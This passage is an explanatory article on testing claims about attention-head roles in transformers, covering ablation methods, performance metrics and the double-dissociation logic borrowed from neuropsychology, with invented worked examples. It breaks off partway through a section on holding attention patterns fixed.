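# Double dissociation and specificity tests for attention-head roles in transformer circuits

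## Attention heads, ablation and claims about a head's role

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, produces a score for each possible next token. It has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have given many of these heads names such as "previous-token head" or "induction head". Giving a head such a name makes a role claim, which is a claim that the head performs a particular function and not merely that it affects some outcome.

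Researchers usually support a claim about a head's role with ablation, which means switching the head off, running the model again and checking what got worse. But ablating a head can make a behaviour worse even if the head has no specific role in that behaviour. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with specificity tests, including double dissociation, which the field borrowed from research on brain injuries.

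### How a head moves information

Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a list of numbers that stands for the token). Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

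Two separate sets of weights govern what a head does, and one of them determines where it attends. The head computes a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, from the stream vector xᵢ at position i, and a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, from the vector at every position j up to and including i. The score for attending from i to j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of dimensions (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). A softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one and form the head's attention pattern.

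The other set determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

hᵢ = W_O rᵢ

The head computes a value vector from each position and averages these vectors, weighted by the attention pattern. The averaged vector is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. The output projection, W_O, maps the averaged vector to one the size of the residual stream.

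Textbooks usually present the output projection as one large matrix that acts on the concatenated results of all the heads in a layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …, with one term for each head. Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream independently of the other heads in the layer, so it makes sense to remove one head and leave the others running.

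Heads in later layers can use what earlier heads wrote, because a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each head writes into only a small subspace, so the stream can hold the outputs of many heads at once. A later head depends on an earlier one if its W_Q, W_K or W_V reads from the subspace the earlier head wrote to. The earlier head changes where the later one attends if the dependence runs through the query or key, and what the later one moves if it runs through the value.

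### The induction circuit

Given the tokens A B C A, a model that has picked up the pattern that B follows A should predict B next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components and their connections that together carry out one behaviour. In the small models they studied, the circuit consists of two heads in different layers.

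The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's stream. Position 2, which holds B, gets a mark meaning "preceded by A", position 3 gets "preceded by B", and position 4 gets "preceded by C". The head writes these marks on any text, whether or not it contains a repetition.

The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from the marks. The query matches the key at position 2, "preceded by A", so most of the attention goes there. The value at position 2 comes from the token itself, B, rather than from the mark, and the output projection writes it into position 4 in a form that raises B's logit (the raw score of a candidate next token).

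A single layer cannot do this because, without an earlier head, the key at position 2 contains nothing about position 1 for a query to match. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier context, an ability they otherwise never develop much.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the names fit such heads. He replaced their real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this undid. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head, so the name was close to a full description in this case. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and also matching on the two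 preceding tokens recovered a further 10%. The name "induction head" therefore left out a good part of what the head was doing.

The name "induction head" also doesn't specify a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raises the attended token's logit. They report signs that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has heads that meet this definition without using a previous-token mark. Instead, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends one place further along.

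### Three ways to switch a head off

Ablation replaces a head's output with something else, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment can show. The head's output on an input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over some set of texts and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on x. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), the deviation on another input x′.

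Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero to test what happens when the head contributes nothing. Olsson and colleagues, who used it, compare it loosely to knocking out a gene. The drawback is that zero is an arbitrary value for a network that was never trained with the head silent. If later layers rely on the head's mean output μ as a constant background, removing it can disturb them even when the head carries no information about the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) regards zero ablation as the more aggressive choice for this reason, because removing an irrelevant head may push relevant components into a range where they no longer work.

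Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the part of a head's output that varies from text to text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method deletes what varies across the reference texts and preserves what is constant across them. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference texts. If they are all repeated sequences, the average still includes whatever the head writes on every repeated sequence, so the ablation doesn't remove it. An average over general text would include little of it.

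Resample ablation is a narrower test of whether the output depends on a particular difference between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing an activation with its value on a prompt about the Louvre tests for information about the landmark. Using an Italian version of the prompt would test for information about the language instead. Some researchers draw the other input at random. For example, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes shifting activations along within a batch of 25 texts. A random draw tests for dependence on anything that differs between the inputs, because the researcher doesn't choose the difference.

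Researchers must also choose how much of a head's effect to ablate. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation from a "pattern-preserving" one, which removes the head's effect on what later heads write but keeps its effect on where they attend. In the induction circuit above, the previous-token head contributes only by changing where the induction head attends, so a pattern-preserving ablation would miss its contribution completely. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of ablation in a vision model, notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit, including the replacement value and the reference distribution. Different kinds of ablation sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same head.

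### Measuring the damage

The readout is whatever a researcher measures after an ablation. It is most often performance on a task, but it can also be another head's attention pattern. Suppose a prompt says that John and Mary went out, then stops just before naming the person John gave a drink to. The correct continuation is "Mary", and three measures of performance on this task are common.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token gets the highest score. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right token: log p(Mary) = z(Mary) − log Σ exp z(t), where z is the logit and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Many papers report loss, which is the negative of this log-probability. The logit difference, z(Mary) − z(John), equals log p(Mary) − log p(John) because the sum cancels.

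An invented example shows how accuracy, log-probability and logit difference can disagree. Mary, the correct answer, has a logit of 8 and John has a logit of 5, ignoring all other tokens. Ablating one head lowers Mary's logit to 6. Accuracy doesn't change, because Mary's logit is still higher than John's, but the log-probability falls from −0.05 to −0.31 and the logit difference falls from 3 to 1. Ablating a second head as well lowers Mary's logit by another 1.5, which puts it below John's, so accuracy on this prompt drops from one to zero. Measured by accuracy, the whole effect comes from the second head, although the first contributed more. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this threshold effect and put most trust in the logit difference when measures disagree.

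They also list flaws in the logit difference. It ignores any change that raises or lowers both names' logits equally, so it is useful for testing which name the model prefers but can mislead about whether the model predicts a name at all. It can also change only because the wrong name's logit changed. On a prompt the model normally gets right, an ablation that flattens all the logits towards one value shrinks the difference too, so a model that has lost one skill can get the same score as a model that has lost most of them.

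Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning (a model's ability to predict better as it sees more text) by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Ablating most heads other than the induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which left the model with more to gain from context.

### Active, necessary, specific, and performing the function

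Four statements about a head tend to run together in practice, and each needs its own evidence.

A head is active on a task if it attends strongly to relevant tokens or writes a large vector. This is the weakest of the four claims about a head's role. Kadem and Zheng review early ablation work in which heads with high attention weights could be removed with little effect on performance. In one of those studies, heads that attended strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words were essential despite their lower average attention.

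A head is necessary for a task if ablating it impairs the task. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models removed nearly all in-context learning. This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary in those models, but they did no ablations in their large models. A lack of impairment is weaker evidence that a head has no role, because if either of two heads can do a job, ablating only one may not impair the task.

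A head is specific if ablating it impairs only the claimed function. Testing this requires also measuring the model's performance outside that function.

Saying that a head performs a named function is a further claim. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Ablating the head breaks the completion, but it would be wrong to call it a Nobel head. The same head could also supply previous-token information to an induction circuit. Ablating it would then damage two different behaviours, and "previous-token head" would still be the correct name. Specificity therefore has to be judged against the claimed function, which may not correspond to any single task.

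A head's name can also be too narrow. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met their definition of an induction head on random tokens and also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns. Showing that such a head copies repeated text would not show that this is its only function.

The model receives many rarer words in pieces. Suppose a head, J, carries information about the first piece to the position of the last, so that later layers can treat the word as one unit. One researcher ablates J and tests the model on repeating lists of surnames. Accuracy falls from 96% to 20%, and she reports an induction head. A second tests recall of capital cities, sees a similar drop and reports a fact-recall head. A third, working on translation, reports a translation head. All three ran the same experiment equally well but misidentified J's role.

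Ablating J would make performance on the surname task collapse whether J performed induction or every task depended on J. Because the collapse is about equally likely under both hypotheses, it favours neither, and measuring its size more precisely would not change that. Comparing J with randomly chosen heads does not help either, because J matters far more than a random head on every task. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the surname researcher would also have had to look at the effect on the capitals task.

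Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five language models, then ablated each circuit. On five of the tasks, this hurt performance clearly more than ablating a random set with the same number and types of components, so by that standard these circuits were necessary. But ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance about as much. The average difference in accuracy between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another.

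This evidence concerns sets of components and does not transfer directly to single heads, because much of the overlap came from MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of a transformer, which process each position separately). In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were attention heads. One of these heads attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. The other two attended to task-relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. But it describes where the heads attend, so it is better evidence of when they are active than of what they do.

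## The logic of single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, also have to tell a specific loss from a general one. They give a patient who fails one task a second task. If the patient passes it, they look for another patient who passes the first task but fails the second.

Carrying this reasoning over to heads requires a measure of how much harm an ablation does:

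D(A, X) = (intact score on X) − (score on X with A ablated)

Here A is a head or set of heads, X is a task, and higher scores are better. In a single dissociation, ablating A impairs X and spares another task, Y, so D(A, X) is large and D(A, Y) is close to zero. A double dissociation needs another set of heads, B, and two inequalities:

D(A, X) > D(B, X) and D(B, Y) > D(A, Y)

In the crossed pattern, ablating A hurts task X more than ablating B does, and ablating B hurts task Y more than ablating A does. For example, A and B might be token and concept induction heads, with verbatim copying as X and translation as Y.

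### Teuber's second patient

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs Teuber's argument, which began with the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. Teuber wanted to know whether the temporal lobes serve vision in particular.

One check is to test the same patient's sense of touch. Teuber thought that a normal result would prove little, because visual discrimination might be more vulnerable to the damage. He had in mind Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex disrupted its memory of a complex maze, wherever the damage was, while memory of a simpler maze survived damage to as much as half the cortex. Remembering the complex maze required more cortex but no particular region, so the difference is not evidence that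 rats have a brain region for complex mazes.

Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who fails at touch but succeeds at vision. If vision were only more fragile than touch, no such patient should exist.

Two memory patients show why the second case matters. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After surgery on his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the theory, because long-term memory was supposed to need everything that short-term memory needs plus something extra, and the surgery could have removed the extra part. More cases like HM's would therefore not have counted against the theory. KF, who had an injury to the left parietal lobe, showed the opposite pattern. Given two digits, he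 could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this reading of the case to Tim Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible.

### What one shared resource can produce

In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for a misleading dissociation that arises because one task is harder than the other. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't imply a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

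A resource, in this sense, is anything that a lesion can reduce and that performance depends on. In a transformer, it might be how cleanly the residual stream carries the identity of each token. Suppose that tasks X and Y both depend on one such resource, and that neither score ever falls as the resource rises. The numbers here are invented:

| Resource left | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
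| 100 (intact) | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 95 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 |

Ablating A leaves 60 units of the resource and lowers performance by 40 points on X and 5 on Y. This single dissociation occurs because X needs more of the resource than Y does at this level of damage, even though no part of the system serves X in particular. The result could still be mistaken for good evidence that A serves X.

Ablating B leaves only 20 units, so the damage is 80 points on X and 95 on Y. A hurts X more than it hurts Y, and B hurts Y more than it hurts X. This is not a double dissociation, because B is only a bigger lesion than A and does more damage to both tasks. The crossed pattern of a double dissociation requires A to hurt X more than B does, and here A hurts X half as much.

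No other choice of numbers would help. The score on X is f(r) and the score on Y is g(r), where r is the amount of the resource left and neither function falls as r rises. Ablating A leaves r_A and ablating B leaves r_B.

- If D(A, X) > D(B, X), then f(r_A) < f(r_B), because the intact score on X is the same in both and cancels. Since f never falls as r rises, r_A < r_B.
- If D(B, Y) > D(A, Y), then g(r_B) < g(r_A) for the same reason, so r_B < r_A.

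Both cannot be true, so a single resource of this kind cannot produce the crossed pattern.

The usual definition of a double dissociation in neuropsychology compares each patient's score on one task with the same patient's score on the other. Shallice showed that two degrees of damage to one system can satisfy this definition. Comparing the two patients on each task rules this out. Davies adds that the problem can remain even if each patient performs within the normal range on their better task, because the difference between the patients on that task may still be too small to count. John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), calls the version that compares only each patient's own scores a weak double dissociation and reports that a simple neural network can produce it rather easily.

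### Why the crossed pattern does not need a common scale

A single dissociation compares damage on X with damage on Y, and it is often unclear what would make the two comparable. Suppose the score is the probability that the model gives to the right token (again with invented numbers):

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A ablated | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B ablated | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Ablating A lowers probability by 0.30 on X and 0.15 on Y, so A seems to matter more for X. The drops in log-probability are 0.41 on X and 1.39 on Y, which suggest the opposite. Neither scale is the correct one, so the claim about A depends on which one the researcher used.

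The crossed pattern is the same on both scales. On X, ablating A does more damage than ablating B in both probability (0.30 against 0.10) and log-probability (0.41 against 0.12). On Y, ablating B does more damage (0.18 against 0.15 in probability, 2.30 against 1.39 in log-probability). D(A, X) > D(B, X) means only that the score on X is lower with A ablated than with B ablated, and any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher preserves that order. The crossed pattern therefore remains even if X and Y are each rescaled differently in this way.

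A single dissociation avoids the scale problem in one case, when ablating A leaves the score on Y exactly unchanged, because the damage to Y is then zero on every scale. The shared resource could still explain the result, since Y may need so little of it that the loss makes no difference.

The guarantee covers a rescaling of the final score, but not a change of metric that acts on each prompt before averaging. Suppose ablating A leaves the right token with a probability of 0.5 on each of two prompts, while ablating B leaves it with 0.99 on one and 0.10 on the other. Average probability is lower with A ablated (0.50 against about 0.55), but average log-probability is lower with B ablated (−1.16 against −0.69). Anyone who makes such a change has to check the crossed pattern again. A coarse metric can also turn a real difference into a tie, most often when scores are near the floor or the ceiling.

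### The dissociation matrix

The same comparison extends to any number of head sets and tasks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuits, recommends ablating each circuit in turn, measuring performance on every task, and recording the damage in a grid. If each circuit serves its own task, the large numbers fall on the diagonal.

The grid below gives invented accuracy losses in percentage points. J is the previous section's imaginary head, which every task depends on, and A and B are two other sets of heads.

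| Ablated | Surnames | Capitals | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 30 |
| J | 76 | 70 | 72 |

A and B show the crossed pattern on surnames and capitals, since 60 is more than 5 and 45 is more than 4. J does not cross with either, because ablating it does the most damage in every column. A uniformly high row like J's suggests a general bottleneck.

Translation performance drops whatever the researcher ablates. A uniformly high column can mean that the computation for the task is spread over many heads, or that the task is fragile and almost any disturbance impairs it. The researcher can't tell which from the grid. Ablating randomly chosen heads would help, because that should also impair a fragile task.

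Calling a row "uniformly high" compares damage across tasks, which reintroduces the scale problem. Dividing a row's diagonal entry by its other entries to get an index of specificity has the same problem. Ranking the head sets within each column avoids it, because J ranks first in all three columns on any scale.

One shared resource could explain the whole table if and only if every column ranks the rows in the same order (allowing ties), meaning that no two rows cross on any two columns. In a large table, though, noise alone can be expected to produce some crossings. Ten head sets and ten tasks, for example, give 2,025 ways to choose two rows and two columns.

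### When a single process does cross

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation. The proof above rules this out only under the assumption that both tasks benefit from the resource.

Ablating A and B can produce a crossed pattern of deficits even if they only affect a single tendency in opposite directions. Suppose a model has an adjustable tendency to repeat names it has just seen. Strengthening it improves performance at copying a list of surnames but worsens performance on a task in which the latest name is the wrong answer. Ablating A weakens the tendency and breaks the copying. Ablating B, a set of heads that suppresses the tendency, strengthens it and breaks the other task. This shared tendency is often detectable in the data, because each ablation should improve the task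 it doesn't break, unless performance on that task can't get any better.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association. It requires one comparison between conditions in which the scores on both tasks move in the same direction, and another in which they move in opposite directions. A single underlying variable cannot produce both results if each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as that variable increases.

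An ablation experiment can often pass this test without extra runs, because the intact model counts as a condition. Suppose A and B show the crossed pattern and ablating A also lowers the score on Y slightly. Going from the intact model to the one without A lowers both scores, while going from the model without A to the one without B raises the score on X and lowers the score on Y. This rules out a single variable driving both scores. It doesn't rule out such a variable combined with some general disruption from every ablation, but that combination would also count as two processes.

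In *Beyond Existence* (2003), Helena Kadlec and Iris van Rooij worked out which assumptions each inference needs. If both scores rise with the process, the crossed pattern alone rules out a single process. If each score moves in one direction but the directions may differ, the researcher needs a reversed association to rule one out. If a score can rise and then fall, even a reversed association does not rule out a single process.

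They also corrected Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently. In the counterexample, a process p helps a task directly but also drives another process that harms it, for a total score of p − p². The score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, so a reversed association is possible even though p alone determines the score.

Even when results rule out a single process, they don't show how much the two tasks overlap. For example, one resource might matter twice as much to X as to Y, and another twice as much to Y as to X. If ablating A reduces the first resource, it might lower the score on X by 40 points and on Y by 20, while ablating B reduces the second and lowers the score on X by 20 and on Y by 40. The effects cross over even though A and B both contribute to both tasks. This pattern supports the comparative conclusion that A matters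 more to X than B does and B matters more to Y than A does.

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives an extreme example of the overlap. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The double dissociation is complete, even though people digest both foods with the same system, apart from a few chemical details.

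In Chater's other example, someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both activities normally use the right hand and the legs, so the dissociation comes entirely from what each person can do instead. Two heads could dissociate in the same way if one task had a backup only for the first head and the other task had a backup only for the second.

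### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists often took double dissociation as evidence of modules, meaning separate components that each serve one ability. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, David Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in an artificial neural network that had no module for either. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words of both kinds by way of their meanings, and it used all its connections for both.

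One pathway produced a rough first version of the meaning from the letters, and a second, a loop between the meaning units and a set of "clean-up" units, refined it. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letter units severely impaired abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they benefited more from the clean-up loop, while abstract words depended more on the first version.

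The two pathways did different jobs, and the effects of damaging them reflected this, but it would have been wrong to call them an "abstract-word module" and a "concrete-word module". Bullinaria argues that the only real disagreement is over whether to call the pathways modules at all. For research on attention heads, the result is a reason to be careful about naming a component after the task it affects most, but not a reason to doubt that the components differ.

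Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size, and those results are harder to explain away. According to the summary in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage to either pathway could yield a double dissociation, with some damaged networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. Which type of word a network was worse at depended partly on which connections it happened to lose.

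Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that this fully explains the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network, which they regard as the two tails of a bell curve. Davies describes a larger experiment of the same kind, in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained a network to form plurals and past tenses and then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By a strict criterion, 126 copies had lost the irregular verbs and kept the regular ones, and one copy showed the reverse.

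Double dissociations do occur in a single-route network, but very rarely. Davies puts the probability at about 1.3 in a million. Searching for them is risky, because someone who inspected all 13,720 copies and published the best pair would have a result that looked impressive. A small transformer with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads to search. A double dissociation is much better evidence if the researcher chose the heads for some other reason, such as where they attend, before looking at the effects of damaging them.

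Bullinaria found that many apparent double dissociations disappear in larger networks. In a small network, losing one unit can change the output so much that the unit is in effect a module. When he spread the work over more units, he found only single dissociations, apart from weak double dissociations and a full crossover. He got the crossover by carefully balancing how regular the items were against how often the network had seen them, and by using two types of damage (removing units and removing connections). This is a reason to use the same type of ablation on both sets of heads, because zero-ablating one and mean-ablating the other would introduce a second type of damage.

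### The Donkey Kong transistor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the lesion method on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

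The chip has 3,510 transistors. Removing any one of 1,565 of them had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and one whose removal stops only Space Invaders form a clean double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" and expect that the pattern would not carry over to other games. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as binary adders, and a game may need a particular circuit because of how its program happens to use the chip. This does not make the transistors specific to Donkey Kong in any useful sense.

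This is a more serious problem for claims about heads than the shared resource is. Comparing games correctly identifies the 1,560 transistors whose loss stops every game, which are the chip's version of the all-purpose head J, but it cannot show what the other transistors do. Each game uses many functions at once, so knowing which game fails says little about which function the chip has lost. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. For heads, this means using tasks that isolate the claimed function, and testing the claim on new tasks that need the same function for a different purpose. For example, an induction head should matter for repeated surnames, code and random tokens.

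### Evidence rather than proof

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" that a region has a specific function. Few of his successors defended that claim. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later called the argument pragmatic but no less valuable for that. Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, held that researchers are inferring the best explanation of the data and that other explanations are always possible.

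Davies builds his defence on this. Critics who construct a network with a double dissociation and no modules have refuted a rule of logic that, he argues, neuropsychologists never relied on. All scientific evidence is compatible with more than one theory. What matters is how much more probable the evidence is on one theory than on another, which Bayes' theorem expresses as:

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

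T₁ is the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ is the theory that two systems do, and DD is the double dissociation. The ratio in the first brackets on the right measures how far the evidence should shift opinion. Davies illustrates this with made-up probabilities for the double dissociation of 0.001 under T₁ and 0.0255 under T₂, which give a ratio of 25.5. Learning that the two patients have damage in different places raises the ratio to 50.5. T₁ may still be the more probable theory if the other evidence for it was strong enough.

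Coltheart's version of the inference also relies on two assumptions about brains. The first, which he calls subtractivity, is that damage can remove components but not add new ones. The second, universality, is that all healthy people have the same cognitive components. Without universality, the difference between two patients might predate their injuries.

The critics' position is close to this one. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle for discovering modules, but he accepts that data from patients can constrain theories, case by case. He also grants that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot produce it.

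The ratio depends on which theories are being compared, so the same experiment can be strong evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. If A and B are both all-purpose heads that differ only in how much damage their loss does, the crossed pattern should almost never appear, so finding it is strong evidence against that theory. But losing a transistor in an adding circuit that only Donkey Kong uses would do exactly the same damage as losing a true Donkey Kong transistor. The ratio is then one, and the result should not change anyone's mind about which kind of transistor it is.

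### What changes when the patient is a transformer

HM and KF were different people, and nobody had measured their memories in the same way before their injuries, so comparing them requires assuming that they started out alike. In a transformer, a researcher can ablate head A, restore it, and ablate head B in the same model on the same prompts. The intact score is then the same for both ablations, as the proof requires. Universality becomes an issue again if the researcher wants to extend the result to another model. The researcher can also ablate A and B together, or ablate every head in turn, while no ethical study could do the equivalent in patients.

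Ablation is also exact, removing only the output of the chosen heads. Brain injuries spread across neighbouring regions, so patients often lose two abilities only because the tissue supporting them is close together. In a transformer, the researcher knows that A and B are in different places, which on Davies's argument makes a double dissociation more informative. However, Jonas and Kording had all these advantages too, and their precise lesions did not help them identify the function of any transistor.

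After brain damage, patients recover, relearn and find new ways of doing things, which can change the pattern that a neuropsychologist measures. Bullinaria notes that relearning in networks can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or the reverse, and can even flip the direction of a dissociation in one patient. A transformer's weights stay fixed after ablation, so the damage shows the original system minus one part, as subtractivity requires. Later heads may still compensate for some of the loss within the same forward pass (a single run of the model), but they do so with mechanisms the model already had.

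Later layers have no time to adapt to the loss of the head, so some of the damage may come from the sudden change and not from losing what the head computed. With a little further training, the model might do the task well without the head. D(A, X) therefore measures how much the model, as trained, relies on A for X, which can be far more than X requires.

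## Ablating one stage of a circuit while reading the others

The comparisons so far used the model's final answer as the readout, but researchers can also record what other heads do after an ablation. In a two-stage circuit, they can ablate the induction head and check whether the previous-token head still attends to the previous token, then ablate the previous-token head and check whether the induction head still finds its target. If the first ablation leaves the previous-token head intact and the second destroys the induction head's attention pattern, the result would not be enough to show that the two heads have dissociated.

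### Two ablations and three readouts

Suppose a model has one head of each kind and reads a list of random tokens that repeats. Previous-token attention is the share of the first head's attention that goes to the token just before. Induction attention is the share of the second head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Copying is the model's accuracy on the repeated part. With invented numbers, a textbook result would look like this:

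| | Previous-token attention | Induction attention | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Previous-token head ablated | 0.95 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Induction head ablated | 0.95 | 0.80 | 6% |

Each ablated head keeps its own attention pattern because ablation replaces the head's output, which the model computes after the pattern. The results in these two cells were therefore guaranteed by the method.

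The cell that is supposed to show sparing, the 0.95 after ablation of the induction head, could not either. A head in layer k computes its attention pattern from the residual stream entering layer k, which contains only the embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers. Replacing the output of a head in layer m changes the stream only after layer m. Every head in layer m or earlier therefore keeps exactly the same pattern at every position, as long as the input is fixed and the model runs once.

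This is true whatever the model has learned. Ablating any other head in the induction head's layer, or a head with random weights, would also leave the previous-token head unaffected. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, as it was for the Donkey Kong transistor. The check is still worth running because it can catch mistakes in the code. If the earlier pattern changes by more than rounding error, the script has probably ablated the wrong head, left a previous ablation switched on, or changed the prompt between runs.

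The remaining three cells are informative. The most interesting result is the fall in induction attention from 0.80 to 0.03, because it could easily not have happened. Some induction heads reported in GPT-2 find their target by position instead of through a previous-token mark, and a head of that kind should keep its pattern when the previous-token head is ablated. The fall needs a control, since removing an early head may disturb many later ones. Ablating other heads in the same early layer, and measuring the attention patterns of other late heads, would show whether the damage is specific to this pair.

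### An order of stages, not a double dissociation

If damaging A disturbs B but damaging B never disturbs A, then A probably comes first. This asymmetry would be a discovery in a system with unknown wiring, but a transformer's layer numbers already give the order. The experiment also shows that the later head uses the earlier one, which can't be inferred from the layer numbers alone.

The two heads form a chain, so ablating either one stops the copying. This is not a double dissociation, which would require a second behaviour, with each ablation impairing one behaviour and sparing the other.

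Counting induction attention as the second "behaviour" doesn't establish a double dissociation, even if the results satisfy both inequalities. Suppose the two copying scores were swapped, so that ablating the previous-token head left 6% and ablating the induction head left 4%. The first ablation would then do more damage to induction attention, and the second would do more damage to copying. But the first inequality follows from the architecture, because ablating the induction head's output can't damage its own attention pattern, and the second is only a two-point difference between two near-total losses.

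### Where sparing could have failed

A second behaviour makes the test informative if it uses the earlier head but not the later one. For example, in the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a previous-token head supplies "Nobel" and a neuron produces the completion. Ablating the induction head could damage this completion, because the answer depends on every layer. If the model still writes "Prize" but can no longer repeat a list of surnames, the induction head shows a single dissociation. Ablating the previous-token head should break both behaviours. Together, these results would show that the previous-token head has a use outside induction, and that ablating the induction head did not simply disrupt the model.

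The guarantee also fails to hold when the model generates text. With the induction head ablated, the model may choose a different token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The previous-token head then has a different token to copy, and its attention may also shift if it depends partly on content. The ablation has then affected the previous-token head through the text, not through a connection inside the model. Running the intact model on the altered text distinguishes these two routes, because any change caused by the text alone will also appear there.

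The third exception is training, during which later layers do influence earlier ones. The experiments on this exception build on another way of separating stages.

### Holding the attention patterns fixed

The invented table doesn't show how ablating the previous-token head stops the copying. The ablation might only make the induction head attend to the wrong position, or it might also remove something that the induction head copies. Restoring the induction head's original attention pattern after the ablation can distinguish these possibilities.

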